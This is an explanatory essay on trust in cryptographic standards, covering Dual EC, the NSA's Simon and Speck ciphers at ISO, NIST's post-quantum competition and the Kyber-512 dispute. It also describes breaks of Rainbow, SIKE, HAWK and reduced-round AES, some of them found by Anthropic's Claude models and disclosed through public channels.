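A designer could also hide a trapdoor in constants less conspicuous than P and Q. NIST's digital signature standard recommends elliptic curves that the NSA generated by feeding starting values, called seeds, into a published procedure. Felten explains that if the NSA knew of a secret weakness affecting one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds and submitted one that produced a weak curve. Neither he nor Preneel knew of any evidence that it did so, and Preneel says most experts believe the curves are sound.

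Felten proposed that NIST generate such values itself in a public ceremony. Two rival states could generate them jointly. Each would choose a random number and publish its hash, and both would then reveal their numbers and derive the constants from the two combined. Neither could change its number after seeing the other's, so neither could steer the result.

### Simon and Speck

The NSA published two families of block ciphers, Simon and Speck, in June 2013, three months before the Snowden stories about standards. Both are for small devices with little computing power or energy. Simon is efficient in hardware and Speck in software, and each comes in ten versions with different block and key sizes. The NSA published full specifications but no design rationale, which designers of new ciphers normally supply.

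In late 2014 an ISO working group on cryptography began considering Simon and Speck for its standard on lightweight block ciphers. ISO's members are national standards bodies, which send experts to meetings and vote on drafts. Of the four that responded to the first consultation, the United States and Russia were in favour and Germany and Norway were against, so the division did not simply follow alliances. ISO appointed two members of the NSA's design team as editors of the proposal, which made them responsible for answering objections to their own ciphers.

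Dual EC came up repeatedly. Experts who attended a 2015 meeting in Jaipur recall that an NSA representative called it the elephant in the room, said the agency had apologised, and thought it was time to move on. About half of the experts who commented before the meeting said they did not yet understand the security of Simon and Speck well enough, and many wanted a design rationale. One of the editors replied that providing one was not the designers' job.

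The NSA relented in 2017, but its document mostly cited outside research. In *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco*, Ashur and Luykx (2018) complained that many questions remained open. One was about the security margin, which the NSA put at no less than 25% of the rounds for every version. Critics tried to reproduce this figure from the document.

Simon with 128-bit blocks and a 128-bit key has 68 rounds. The NSA wrote that a single statistical pattern could be useful to an attacker over 37 rounds, and that combinations of patterns might extend this by 50% in the worst case. Attackers can usually add a round at each end, which gives 37 × 1.5 + 2 = 57.5 rounds and a margin of only about 15%. After critics objected, the NSA changed 50% to 25%, saying that readers had mistaken a very cautious upper limit for an estimate. The same calculation then gives 48.25 rounds and a margin of 29%,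 in line with the original claim. The dispute over this version was therefore about one percentage, and the NSA had not shown how it arrived at either figure. For Speck, the critics calculated margins of 18% at most.

The delegates also asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 of every attack that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors declined to answer. Nobody could have checked a "no" to the second question, and after Dual EC few of the critics would have believed it. Releasing the software and analysis behind the NSA's security estimates would have been more useful, because other cryptographers could then have repeated the work.

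The NSA publicly defended the ciphers on their merits. In a statement that appears on an East Carolina University page, Neal Ziring, one of the agency's technical directors, called them good block ciphers with solid security. He said that the NSA had spent several years analysing them in detail and that academics around the world had studied them since 2014. Nobody had shown a practical attack on the full versions, and the academics' results applied to versions with fewer rounds.

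### A refusal without a break

ISO's rules call for consensus, meaning no important party maintains its opposition on a substantial issue. When it is unclear whether a group has reached consensus, a two-thirds majority may be treated as enough. The first formal ballot, in early 2017, had 15 votes in favour (65% of the votes cast), 8 against and 26 abstentions. The editors then dropped every version with a block smaller than 128 bits. A second ballot went 15 to 7 in favour, just over two-thirds, but the objectors maintained their opposition and the group called a third ballot, which went 14 to 8.

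In April 2018 the delegations meeting in Wuhan voted on whether to continue the project. Eight countries chose to cancel it, four wanted another ballot and four abstained. The working group said that it did not sufficiently understand the ciphers' security properties and that the designers had refused to disclose more. It added that the cancellation was not a judgement on the ciphers' quality.

Tomer Ashur, a member of the Belgian delegation and one of the main opponents, drew a broader conclusion on the same East Carolina University page: if spy agencies could not explain their decisions, nobody could trust them. He found the Russians and Chinese much more cooperative in addressing concerns. (China was seeking ISO approval for its own SM algorithms in the same period.)

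The specifications of Simon and Speck were as open as Dual EC's had been, and the evidence against them was much weaker, since nobody had found anything resembling the relation between P and Q. The difference was that NIST could overrule its critics on Dual EC, while a minority of countries at ISO could hold up the Simon and Speck proposal until the designers satisfied them. The designers therefore had to show that the ciphers deserved trust, whereas Dual EC's critics had been expected to prove that somebody had cheated.

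This protection can also exclude good designs. ISO may well have rejected two good ciphers, and a government could use the same power to block a sound design for commercial or political reasons. The refusal also bound only one committee. A different committee handled the standards for using both ciphers in radio-frequency identification tags, the small chips that identify goods and passes. ISO published those standards in November 2018, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*, and ISO/IEC confirmed the one for Simon in April 2024.

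Any state in an AI agreement could veto a device by refusing to install it, whatever the rules said. The sponsors could still agree in advance which questions a designer must answer and what evidence counts as an answer. Other participants could then tell a state with an unanswered technical objection from one that was only stalling.

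## The NIST post-quantum competition: entrants, rules and selection

A large quantum computer could break the public-key cryptography that protects most internet traffic. Public-key cryptography lets two strangers agree on a secret key and makes digital signatures possible. The common algorithms rely on it being hard to factor large numbers or to reverse the kind of elliptic-curve calculation that Dual EC used, and a quantum computer could do both quickly. AES and hash functions would lose much less of their strength. Nobody has built a large enough quantum computer, but an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and read them once one exists.

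In December 2016, two years after outside advisers had encouraged it to use open competitions, NIST called for replacements, seeking digital signatures and key-encapsulation mechanisms (KEMs). A KEM lets two parties establish a shared secret key. The receiver publishes a public key, which the sender uses to produce a random secret and a ciphertext that hides it. The sender then sends the ciphertext, and the receiver recovers the secret with the private key. Both sides can then use the secret as an AES key.

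NIST calls the process "competition-like". It wanted several algorithms from different branches of mathematics, rather than a single winner, so that one discovery could not break all of its standards.

### From 82 submissions to five selections

*Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) gives the dates up to the first selection. The table adds NIST's later decisions and the separate call for signature schemes it opened in 2022.

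| Call | Date | Stage | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | November 2017 | Submission deadline | 82 |
| Main | December 2017 | First round | 69 |
| Main | January 2019 | Second round | 26 |
| Main | July 2020 | Third round | 15, of which 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| Main | July 2022 | First selection | 4: Kyber (a KEM), and the signature schemes Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ |
| Main | August 2024 | First final standards | 3: Kyber, Dilithium and SPHINCS+ |
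| Main | March 2025 | Further selection | 1: HQC (a KEM) |
| Signatures | June 2023 | Submission deadline | 50 |
| Signatures | July 2023 | First round | 40 |
| Signatures | October 2024 | Second round | 14 |
| Signatures | May 2026 | Third round | 9 |

The first standards took seven years and eight months from the call, compared with just over four years for AES. NIST also had many more candidates to examine, 69 against 15. Some teams with similar designs merged their entries. *Status Report on the First Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization Process*, by Alagic, Alperin-Sheriff and colleagues, lists 17 KEMs or encryption schemes in the second round, including ROLLO, a merger of three earlier entries, and nine signature schemes.

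When NIST standardised the algorithms, it renamed Kyber to ML-KEM, Dilithium to ML-DSA and SPHINCS+ to SLH-DSA. Falcon's standard was still a draft in August 2026, according to Encryption Consulting (2026). HQC relies on error-correcting codes and gives NIST a second KEM in case somebody breaks ML-KEM.

NIST called for more signature schemes because two of the three it had chosen, Dilithium and Falcon, use the same kind of mathematics. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2024) explain in *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* that NIST admitted the 40 entries solely because each included the required working code, test results, written specification and patent statements. NIST did not consider security until the round began.

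*Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Moody, Alagic and colleagues, 2026) lists the nine schemes that survived the round. NIST expects the current round to last about two years, according to its *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), and plans a conference for 2027. In a reply to that notice, the cryptographer John Mattsson quotes NIST as saying it is unlikely to standardise the multivariate schemes without another round. Four of the nine schemes (MAYO, QR-UOV, SNOVA and UOV) are multivariate, meaning they rely on systems of quadratic equations.

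### Criteria and security categories

As in the AES competition, NIST ranked security first and cost second, but the cost criterion now included the size of keys, signatures and ciphertexts. NIST also defined security for each type of scheme. A general-purpose KEM had to protect a secret even from an attacker who could make the receiver decrypt other ciphertexts. A signature scheme had to prevent an attacker who could obtain signatures on messages of their choice from forging one on a new message. A Prover with a verification device in its own building is in much the same position, because it can influence what the device measures and signs.

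To compare the strength of different designs, NIST defined five categories, each tied to an attack on an existing standard. An algorithm belongs in category 1 if breaking it takes more computation than finding an AES-128 key by trying every possible key. Categories 3 and 5 use AES with longer keys, and categories 2 and 4 use the computation needed to find collisions in hash functions. Teams proposed categories for their own algorithms, which NIST and everyone else could dispute.

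These attacks are hard to compare because they use different resources. Searching for an AES key needs a great deal of computation but almost no memory, whereas the best attacks on some candidates need a great deal of both. NIST required an algorithm to meet its category under any plausible assumption about how to weigh computation, memory, energy and time against each other. It did not specify which assumptions were plausible, and this later caused the most bitter technical argument of the process.

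To avoid repeating its mistake about timing attacks on AES, NIST asked researchers to study side-channel attacks before it chose the winners. These attacks exploit a device's timing, power use or other physical behaviour. Researchers responded with many papers, but NIST found only small differences in how hard the candidates were to protect. The work therefore did little to help NIST choose between them, although it should help people build safer devices.

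### How NIST chose Kyber

Kyber's security relies on a problem called learning with errors. In a small example, the secret is the pair of numbers 3 and 5, and all arithmetic wraps around to 0 at 17. Multiplying them by the public numbers 4 and 7, respectively, and adding the results gives 12 + 35 = 47, which becomes 13. Adding a small random error, say 1, gives the published value, 14. Without the errors, two such equations would be enough to find the secret with school algebra. With hundreds of unknowns and an error in every equation, the same algebra multiplies the errors until they hide the answer.

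Kyber packs its numbers into polynomials, so that a few polynomials represent many equations. This arrangement, called a structured lattice, keeps keys small, but attackers might be able to exploit its regular pattern. FrodoKEM, another candidate, avoids this structure, but its smallest public key is 9,616 bytes, compared with 800 for Kyber's smallest. NIST dropped FrodoKEM because the remaining candidates that avoided structured lattices performed better.

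Three finalists, Kyber, NTRU and Saber, used structured lattices, and NIST had said in advance that it would standardise at most one. Alagic and colleagues say the choice was difficult. They were confident in the security of all three and thought most applications could use any of them. They found the mathematical problem underlying Kyber "marginally more convincing", liked its team's detailed security analysis, and ranked it at or near the top in most speed tests.

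NTRU takes about 11 times as long as Kyber to generate a key on a desktop processor, but the overall difference is much smaller because transmission uses most of the resources. The smallest Kyber version sends 1,568 bytes in total, and the comparable NTRU version sends 1,860. When NIST counted each byte sent as 2,000 processor cycles, NTRU's total was less than 30% higher than Kyber's.

NIST also departed from its own plans. It had intended to pick at most one of Dilithium and Falcon but took both, Dilithium for its simpler design and Falcon because its signatures fit in a single internet packet. SPHINCS+ had been only an alternate, but NIST selected it at once so that the signature schemes it chose would not all depend on lattices. NIST postponed a decision on Classic McEliece, a finalist that cryptographers widely regard as secure, because its public keys are so large that few people seemed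 likely to use it.

NIST published reasons for all of these decisions, and most of the reasons are sensible, but the criteria did not require those choices. Another sponsor could have applied the same rules and standardised NTRU, and losing entrants could not have proved that choice wrong.

### Researchers in China

The AES competition had no accepted entry from China, but the post-quantum process attracted several. *Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) in China and the Development of PQC in Tongsuo* (Wang, 2025) surveys them for the Chinese company Ant Group. The most successful in the main call was LAC, a KEM designed by a team under Xianhui Lu. Most of the team worked at the Institute of Information Engineering, part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. LAC used numbers that fit in one byte, which gave it a 544-byte public key, about two-thirds the size of Kyber's. NIST eliminated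 it after the second round.

NIST's *Round 1 Submissions* also includes KCL, by Yunlei Zhao and three others, and Lepton, by Yu Yu and Jiang Zhang. Neither reached the second round.

Jintai Ding, now at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China, had a larger role. He submitted a KEM called Ding Key Exchange and was on the teams behind two signature schemes, Gui and Rainbow. Rainbow became one of the three signature finalists before an attack eliminated it. Ding was working at the University of Cincinnati when he submitted these designs, so counting them as Chinese entries would be misleading.

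Wang goes further and calls Ding a co-inventor of ML-KEM, but Ding is not among Kyber's ten submitters. The claim presumably rests on a 2012 paper by Ding, Xie and Lin, whom Alagic and colleagues credit with an efficient way of exchanging keys using learning with errors. The errors leave the two parties with slightly different numbers, so one party sends a hint that lets both settle on the same key.

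Teams in China also entered the signature call, with HuFu and SPHINCS-α, but neither reached the second round. In their 2024 report, Alagic and colleagues mainly explain why NIST kept 14 candidates and do not justify in detail why it rejected the others. They say NIST kept a few designs partly for their "uniqueness and elegance". This may be a reasonable way to narrow down 40 candidates, but a government that already suspected NIST of bias would want an explanation of why its own researchers' entry was rejected.

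Chinese researchers also attacked NIST candidates, and Wang lists their results against LUOV, BIKE and Falcon. According to Wang, the post-quantum chips and servers that Chinese companies are developing mainly support NIST's algorithms. Ant Group's open-source library Tongsuo combines NIST's ML-KEM standard with the elliptic curve from China's SM2 standard, so that an attacker would have to break both.

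Using a rival's algorithm as one of two layers requires less trust than relying on it alone. China began NGCC, its own open call, in February 2025. The United States has not had to decide whether to use a Chinese algorithm, because NIST has never standardised a design submitted from China. Wang says Ding co-invented UOV and SNOVA, two of the nine signature schemes that NIST is still reviewing.

### Patents and the delay to Kyber

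NIST required every team to declare the patents it knew of on its own algorithm. This rule did not bind outsiders, or entrants whose patents might cover another team's design. For example, Philippe Gaborit and Carlos Aguilar Melchor were on the HQC team, and the French research centre CNRS owned a patent on their earlier work. Ding also had a patent. If either patent covered Kyber, its owner could demand payment from anyone who used the new standard.

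According to a timeline on Bernstein's site cr.yp.to, an internal NIST document from October 2021 listed the CNRS patent and, with a question mark, Ding's as issues for Kyber. By March 2022, a draft of the selection report named Kyber as the winner and stated that NIST had reached agreements over the patents. In April, NIST told the public that the delay in announcing its choice was legal and procedural, not technical. It announced the choice in July.

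The agreements were still unsigned at that point. Alagic and colleagues wrote that the patent owners would promise not to enforce their rights against people who implemented or used the standard. If the owners had not signed by the end of 2022, NIST might have switched to NTRU, whose patents were no longer an obstacle. NIST announced on 30 November that CNRS and Ding had signed.

Having an acceptable second choice presumably strengthened NIST's bargaining position. But Bernstein (2022) objected at the time that NIST was taking on the patent problem for a design it found only marginally better. He pointed out that both patents had been on NIST's website since 2018, long before the third round.

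NIST published edited excerpts of the licences. In May 2022, Yunlei Zhao said that his patents also covered Kyber. He said he wanted credit, not money. Bernstein asked NIST why it had not posted the licences in full and whether it had examined Zhao's claim. NIST does not appear to have answered either question in the documents in Bernstein's timeline. A patent dispute over verification hardware could be harder to settle, because a government might use a patent held by one of its companies to block a design it disliked.

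### The NSA's part in the process

Bernstein had a stake in the competition. He was on the teams for Classic McEliece, SPHINCS+ and NTRU Prime, and NTRU Prime was a direct rival of Kyber. In March 2022 he filed a freedom-of-information request, *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography*, for NIST's records of the project, including its meetings with the NSA. He quoted an internal NSA history's argument that narrowing encryption to one influential algorithm might drive out competitors. A contest helps an agency that can break the winning algorithm, because it persuades people to use that algorithm.

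In an October 2022 post, Bernstein writes that NIST had delivered nothing by August, when he sued, and that the documents then began to arrive. Some were internal slides marked "not for public distribution", which Bernstein (2022) contrasted with NIST's description of the project as open and transparent. He also noticed that several slide sets summarising a candidate or an attack had only one author, and asked whether NIST had relied on a single employee to read each submission, with nobody checking for errors.

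NIST had published documents in the name of its Post-Quantum Cryptography Team. Bernstein's summary of the records, *NSA-NIST-PQC FOIA highlights*, alleges that more of the team's members came from the NSA than from NIST, and names 11 of them. He also says the two agencies met often and in private, although in 2020 NIST had described the NSA's contribution as a review of a NIST report that led to minor editorial changes.

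The NSA's presence on a team does not prove that it changed any decision. NIST is also expected to consult the NSA, which has more cryptographers than any university. But after Dual EC, NIST had promised to acknowledge the NSA's contributions to its standards, and it still took a lawsuit to find out about the NSA's involvement in this one. Secret access alone would give a rival government reason for distrust, because the NSA could learn which weaknesses worried NIST before the public did.

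Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum work, denied that the agency would ever deliberately weaken a standard for the NSA, according to *Mathematician warns US spies may be weakening next-gen encryption*, a New Scientist article reposted on a cryptography mailing list. Bernstein (2023) complained that the article misreported him. He thought a back door in Kyber was much less plausible than the simpler possibility that the NSA was promoting algorithms it could break.

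### The argument over Kyber-512

This suspicion centred on Kyber-512, the smallest and fastest version of Kyber, which its designers claimed met security category 1. In its call for proposals, NIST estimated that searching for an AES-128 key takes about 2^143 elementary operations, so any attack on Kyber-512 had to take more than that. Cryptographers measure this work in bits, and each extra bit doubles it.

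Bernstein had questioned the claim as early as May 2020, in an official comment on Kyber. The call allowed people to count only operations and ignore the difficulty of accessing a gigantic memory. He considered this way of counting absurd, but argued that if the rules included it, Kyber-512 had to meet the security requirement under it and might not.

In late 2022 NIST defended its plan to standardise Kyber-512 in *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms*. It acknowledged that people could reasonably disagree, but judged that Kyber-512 met category 1 once memory access was realistically accounted for. It estimated that memory access made the attack about 40 bits harder, a factor of roughly a trillion. Bernstein reports in *Structure of memory access in sieving* that Ray Perlner of NIST later said Kyber-512 needed only 6 of those bits, a factor of 64, to meet category 1.

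Bernstein argued on his cr.yp.to blog (2023) that NIST had reached the 40 bits by multiplying the work of calculation by the work of memory access, when it should have added them. In an example with invented figures, each step of an attack takes 1,000 units of work for calculation and 1,000,000 for memory access, or 1,001,000 in total. Multiplying the two figures gives a billion, which makes the attack look about 1,000 times as hard as it is.

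Two further results narrowed the margin. Bernstein and Tung Chou cut almost 10 bits from the operation count, as Bernstein reported in *Reducing "gate" counts for Kyber-512* (2023). If Perlner's figure did not already allow for this, Kyber-512 would need about 16 bits from memory costs, not 6. In 2024 Zhao, Ding and Yang reorganised the attack in a way that, according to Bernstein (2024), makes the memory costs practically disappear.

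Moody replied that NIST disagreed with Bernstein's analysis, according to a New Scientist report relayed by Slashdot. Other cryptographers were divided. In the forum thread *Kyber security level?* (2023), Mike Ounsworth thought Kyber-512's usefulness mattered more than its exact number of bits of security. Daniel Apon, a former NIST employee who had worked on the selection report, accused Bernstein of overwhelming his opponents with more claims than anyone could answer. Mattsson said most of the forum agreed with NIST. Bernstein replied that this was untrue and irrelevant to whether the calculation was correct.

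Bernstein is right that a majority cannot settle an arithmetic question, but the practical danger is easy to exaggerate. Subtracting both the 6 bits and the 10 bits from 143 leaves 2^127 operations, or about 1.7 × 10^38, which no computer could perform. Users can also choose a larger version, as the NSA requires for national security systems. Because of that requirement, the NSA's own use of ML-KEM is not evidence that the smallest version is secure, whereas its approval of AES for classified information covered every key length.

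NIST published enough of its reasoning about Kyber-512's security for Bernstein to criticize it in detail. But NIST also ruled on his objection to its own estimate, and it kept Kyber-512 in the final standard. Two rival states could avoid this problem by sending such objections to reviewers the sponsor had not chosen, and by agreeing on how to measure the computing resources an attack needs before anyone submitted a design.

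## Attacks on post-quantum candidates, by people and by AI systems

Kyber-512 was disputed because it might fall slightly short of its target, but many other post-quantum candidates failed outright, some almost at once. *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020) reports that researchers had attacked eight of the 69 first-round entries by the end of 2017, days after NIST posted them. A competition is supposed to expose bad designs early, so the designs that failed late are better evidence of how far to trust the survivors.

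### Rainbow and SIKE

In February 2022, the cryptographer Ward Beullens published the attack that eliminated Rainbow, a finalist signature scheme dating from 2005. His attack, described in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, recovered a secret key for the smallest second-round version in 53 hours on average.

A Rainbow public key is a list of quadratic equations in about a hundred unknowns. The signer knows a hidden set of vectors that makes the equations easy to solve, but solving them should be infeasible for anyone else. Beullens realised that an attacker can pick a random vector and combine it with the public key to get linear equations. For about one pick in 16, one of the signer's hidden vectors satisfies all of these equations. They then eliminate roughly two-thirds of the unknowns, which leaves a quadratic system small enough to solve on a laptop. Once the attacker has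 one hidden vector, they can quickly recover the rest of the secret key.

SIKE, a KEM, failed that July. It relied on isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another. Each party followed a secret sequence of these maps through an enormous network of curves and published the curve where it ended. Each also published where its sequence sent certain agreed points, so that both could arrive at the same key.

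Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used those extra points in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*. The attacker guesses a small part of the route and uses the points to glue two curves into a two-dimensional object. By a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997, a series of further maps splits this object back into two curves if the guess is right, and almost never otherwise. The attacker can therefore check the route piece by piece. If a route had 100 steps with three options at each, trying whole routes would take up to 3^100 (about 5 × 10^47) attempts, but checking one step at a time would take at most 300. The attack broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core.

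Bernstein (2023) points out in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* that NIST had moved SIKE into its fourth round only a few weeks before it was broken. By then SIKE's underlying idea had been public for 11 years, and Kani's theorem for 25. The theorem comes from a branch of geometry that few cryptographers knew well, so years of public scrutiny had not included people with the relevant expertise.

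NIST had not yet standardised either scheme, so in that sense the process worked. However, the AES competition took only about three years from the formal call to the choice of a winner. At that pace, NIST would have chosen its post-quantum algorithms in early 2020, when Rainbow and SIKE were still candidates and nobody knew how to break them.

### How many designs broke

The number of broken submissions depends on the definition of "broken". Speakers at the 2018 hacker conference 35C3 counted 22 submissions with attacks by late December of that year. Bernstein used a stricter definition in a 2023 study and counted 20 broken during the first round. He counted a submission as broken only if someone had publicly shown that its smallest version is easier to break than AES-128. He treated unclear cases as unbroken and ignored later repairs, judging each design as its team submitted it in 2017.

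Twenty of the 69 post-quantum entries, or 29%, were broken in the first year. This is similar to the share in the AES competition, where Bernstein had earlier estimated that about a third of the 15 candidates were publicly broken within a year.

The later breaks are more troubling. When Bernstein (2023) announced the study that November, he reported that 48% of the 69 submissions had been broken. Of those still unbroken at the end of the first round, 25% had been broken less than five years later. He had earlier used invented figures to illustrate the risk of choosing a surviving submission that would later be broken, and they put that risk at about 1%. The actual rate was over 20 times higher.

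Those figures give a rough idea of what to expect if states open a contest in an immature field and stop after one round. They do not mean that a quarter of well-tested ciphers are unsafe, because the post-quantum entries relied on newer mathematics than the AES candidates did, and a design can count as broken even when attacks on its larger versions remain impractical.

By late 2023, 36% of the submissions NIST selected for the second round had been broken, a higher share than among all submissions that were still unbroken when it chose. Part of the gap may come from counting only the original versions, since NIST could keep a damaged design if its designers could repair it. Researchers also had more reason to attack designs that might become standards than ones NIST had already dropped. Still, the figures don't suggest that NIST's judgement added safety beyond removing designs that others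 had already broken.

Bernstein warns that the true failure rates could be much higher, because his study can count only published attacks. Since 2026, AI systems have been finding some of these attacks.

### HAWK

Researchers have used machine learning in cryptanalysis for years, usually by training a network on samples of encrypted data. *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, a workshop talk from August 2026, distinguishes this from the newer practice of having a large language model study the algorithm itself and work out an attack. The American AI company Anthropic developed two such attacks with its model Claude Mythos Preview and reported them in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026.

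The more damaging attack was against HAWK, the only lattice-based scheme among the nine signature schemes in the third round of NIST's additional call. NIST had already flagged HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" as a challenge when it announced the round.

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. HAWK disguises the simplest one, the grid of points with whole-number coordinates. The secret key is a set of vectors that generates the grid, and the public key gives only the lengths of those vectors and the angles between them. Anyone who can reconstruct a suitable set of vectors from that information can forge signatures.

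Van Gent and Pulles (2025), two researchers at a Dutch institute, proved that an attacker who knew an extra symmetry of HAWK's secret grid, a non-obvious way of mapping it onto itself, could halve the number of bits of security. They did not show how to find such a symmetry. An earlier one, found in 2024, had forced HAWK's designers to amend one of their security assumptions, but it did not let attackers recover the key.

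Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, set out the missing step:

1. HAWK's numbers are polynomials in a symbol ζ. Replacing ζ with −ζ changes the sign of every odd power, so that 3 + 5ζ becomes 3 − 5ζ. Comparing the secret key with its flipped version gives a matrix that encodes an extra symmetry.
2. The attacker cannot calculate this matrix directly. But it is one of the shortest vectors in a second lattice, which anyone can compute from the public key and which has half as many dimensions as the first.
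3. The second lattice is almost as regular as the whole-number grid. An existing algorithm by Léo Ducas can therefore find its shortest vectors through searches in about half its dimensions. For HAWK-512, the original lattice has 1,024 dimensions, the second has 512, and the searches need only 257.
4. The attacker tests the short vectors, identifies the right one and uses van Gent and Pulles's method to recover a working key.

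The table shows the effect on each version. The costs for HAWK-256 come from Anthropic's announcement and the other figures from the paper.

| Version | Largest search before, in dimensions | Largest search after | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

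Anthropic described this as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. That is roughly right for the size of the search, but the exponents in the estimated number of operations fell by only 28% to 41%. The reduction still left HAWK-512 too weak. Breaking it had been estimated to take slightly more than the 2^143 operations that NIST estimates for an AES-128 key search, and the new estimate is about 34 billion times lower than NIST's figure. Doubling the key size would restore the security but remove much of the reason for using HAWK.

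Straznickas and Weis also ran the attack on HAWK-256 and recovered a secret key in a few hours on one server, so an outsider can see that it works without following the algebra. They found that it does not apply to Falcon, the lattice signature scheme NIST had already selected.

In their second-round report, NIST's reviewers encouraged more study of HAWK's underlying problem but noted that earlier techniques seemed inapplicable to the kind of numbers HAWK used. Those techniques relied on complex conjugation, and nobody had published an attack using a different symmetry, the sign change.

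Anthropic says the work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in computing charges. The supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly advised on organisation and software. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another pursued it until it worked.

The company told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, then published it in July and posted it to NIST's public mailing list. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026). That left eight of the nine schemes. As in 2022, the flaw was found during the competition, before anyone relied on the design, but only after HAWK had passed two rounds.

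### Seven rounds of AES

The second July result was an attack on AES-128 reduced to 7 of its 10 rounds. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack of its kind, depending on how one measures the running time. Cryptanalysts had already attacked 7 rounds by the time NIST chose Rijndael as AES, so the security margin is still 3 rounds.

Attacks of this type build a huge table of intermediate results in advance and look for matches. One stage of the older attack had to try 256 possible values of an unknown quantity and look up each in the table. The model devised a fingerprint that stays the same whichever value is correct, which makes those guesses unnecessary. Calculating the fingerprint takes more computation, but further optimisations offset this. The attack is still impractical because it requires somebody to encrypt 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choosing, or about 6 × 10^32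 bytes.

Early runs ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher. A researcher replied with a few lines of encouragement, and the model produced the central idea three days after the last of them. The model took about a week to develop the attack. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct.

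That imbalance matters for any competition that relies on public review. Anyone can test the key that the HAWK attack produces in moments, but reviewers can check an impractical attack on AES only by working through its argument. If models generate such arguments faster than people can check them, reviewers will spend their limited time deciding which claims to read.

Anthropic also reported preliminary results on other ciphers. For LEA, a lightweight cipher in an ISO standard, it described an attack on 13 of 24 rounds that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best earlier attack needed 2^86 operations. It also reported a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, the AES finalist with the large security margin. Neither attack threatens the full cipher, but the results suggest that less-studied designs have more undiscovered weaknesses. Verification hardware would probably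 contain several such designs.

### The November papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four theoretical papers on lattices and attributed them to unreleased Claude models. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for some of the structured lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

In ML-KEM each polynomial has 256 coefficients, so one published polynomial stands for 256 related equations. *Beyond LWE* (2026) describes how cryptographers proved links between problems with this structure and other lattice problems they believe to be hard, but those other problems are also structured. In June the cr.yp.to blog (2026) quoted the reassurance in Kyber's official security analysis that the best known attacks did not use the structure.

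The new algorithm is faster once the problem is large enough. Root.cz, a Czech technology site, reports that its running time is quasi-polynomial when the problem is scaled up in a certain way. A quasi-polynomial running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential one.

Such a method can be important but have no practical use, as two invented formulas illustrate. Suppose existing attacks on a problem of size n take 2^(n/8) operations and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At size 1,024, the existing attacks take 2^128 operations and the new one takes 2^1000. At size 32,768, the new attack takes fewer operations than the existing ones, 2^3375 compared with 2^4096, but nobody could run either.

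Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a 302-digit number, would not break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The group called this amount of computation "galactic". According to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*, the papers did not improve attacks by ordinary computers.

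CIRG still took the result seriously. It expects others to improve the attack soon, and sees the open question as whether improvements could ever reduce the work needed to break the actual standards. Its advice, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, was to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography at the highest security level each application can support, and to combine schemes built on different mathematics. It also asked NIST to standardise more varied public-key systems, even if they are less efficient.

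In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic called ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available. But it said the work had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, and that the other three papers had raised its confidence in unstructured ones. The November result strengthens the case for having a slower backup as well as HQC, but it does not prove that NIST was wrong to drop FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices.

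Anthropic released the main claims in a form that Lean, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, can check line by line, so others can use it to find errors in the algebra. Knodel (2026) cautions in *How to Respond* that a formally verified proof does not establish what the theorem means for the security of a real system. That judgement still came from people, in this case CIRG.

The group's members work at universities and companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and serve in a personal capacity. They include Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Several had seen Anthropic's drafts beforehand. At its launch the group had not explained how it would choose incidents to review or whether it had any formal authority, so it falls short of the neutral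 referee that two governments would need. But it produced an assessment on the day of publication, and neither NIST nor the NSA had picked its members.

### Rumours and undisclosed discoveries

Anthropic sent its drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Word got out, and by 28 November newspapers were reporting rumors that AI companies were withholding major cryptographic findings. People online claimed that somebody had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's public-key cryptography. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said no public information supported the factoring claim, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'*, and nothing in the November papers supports it either.

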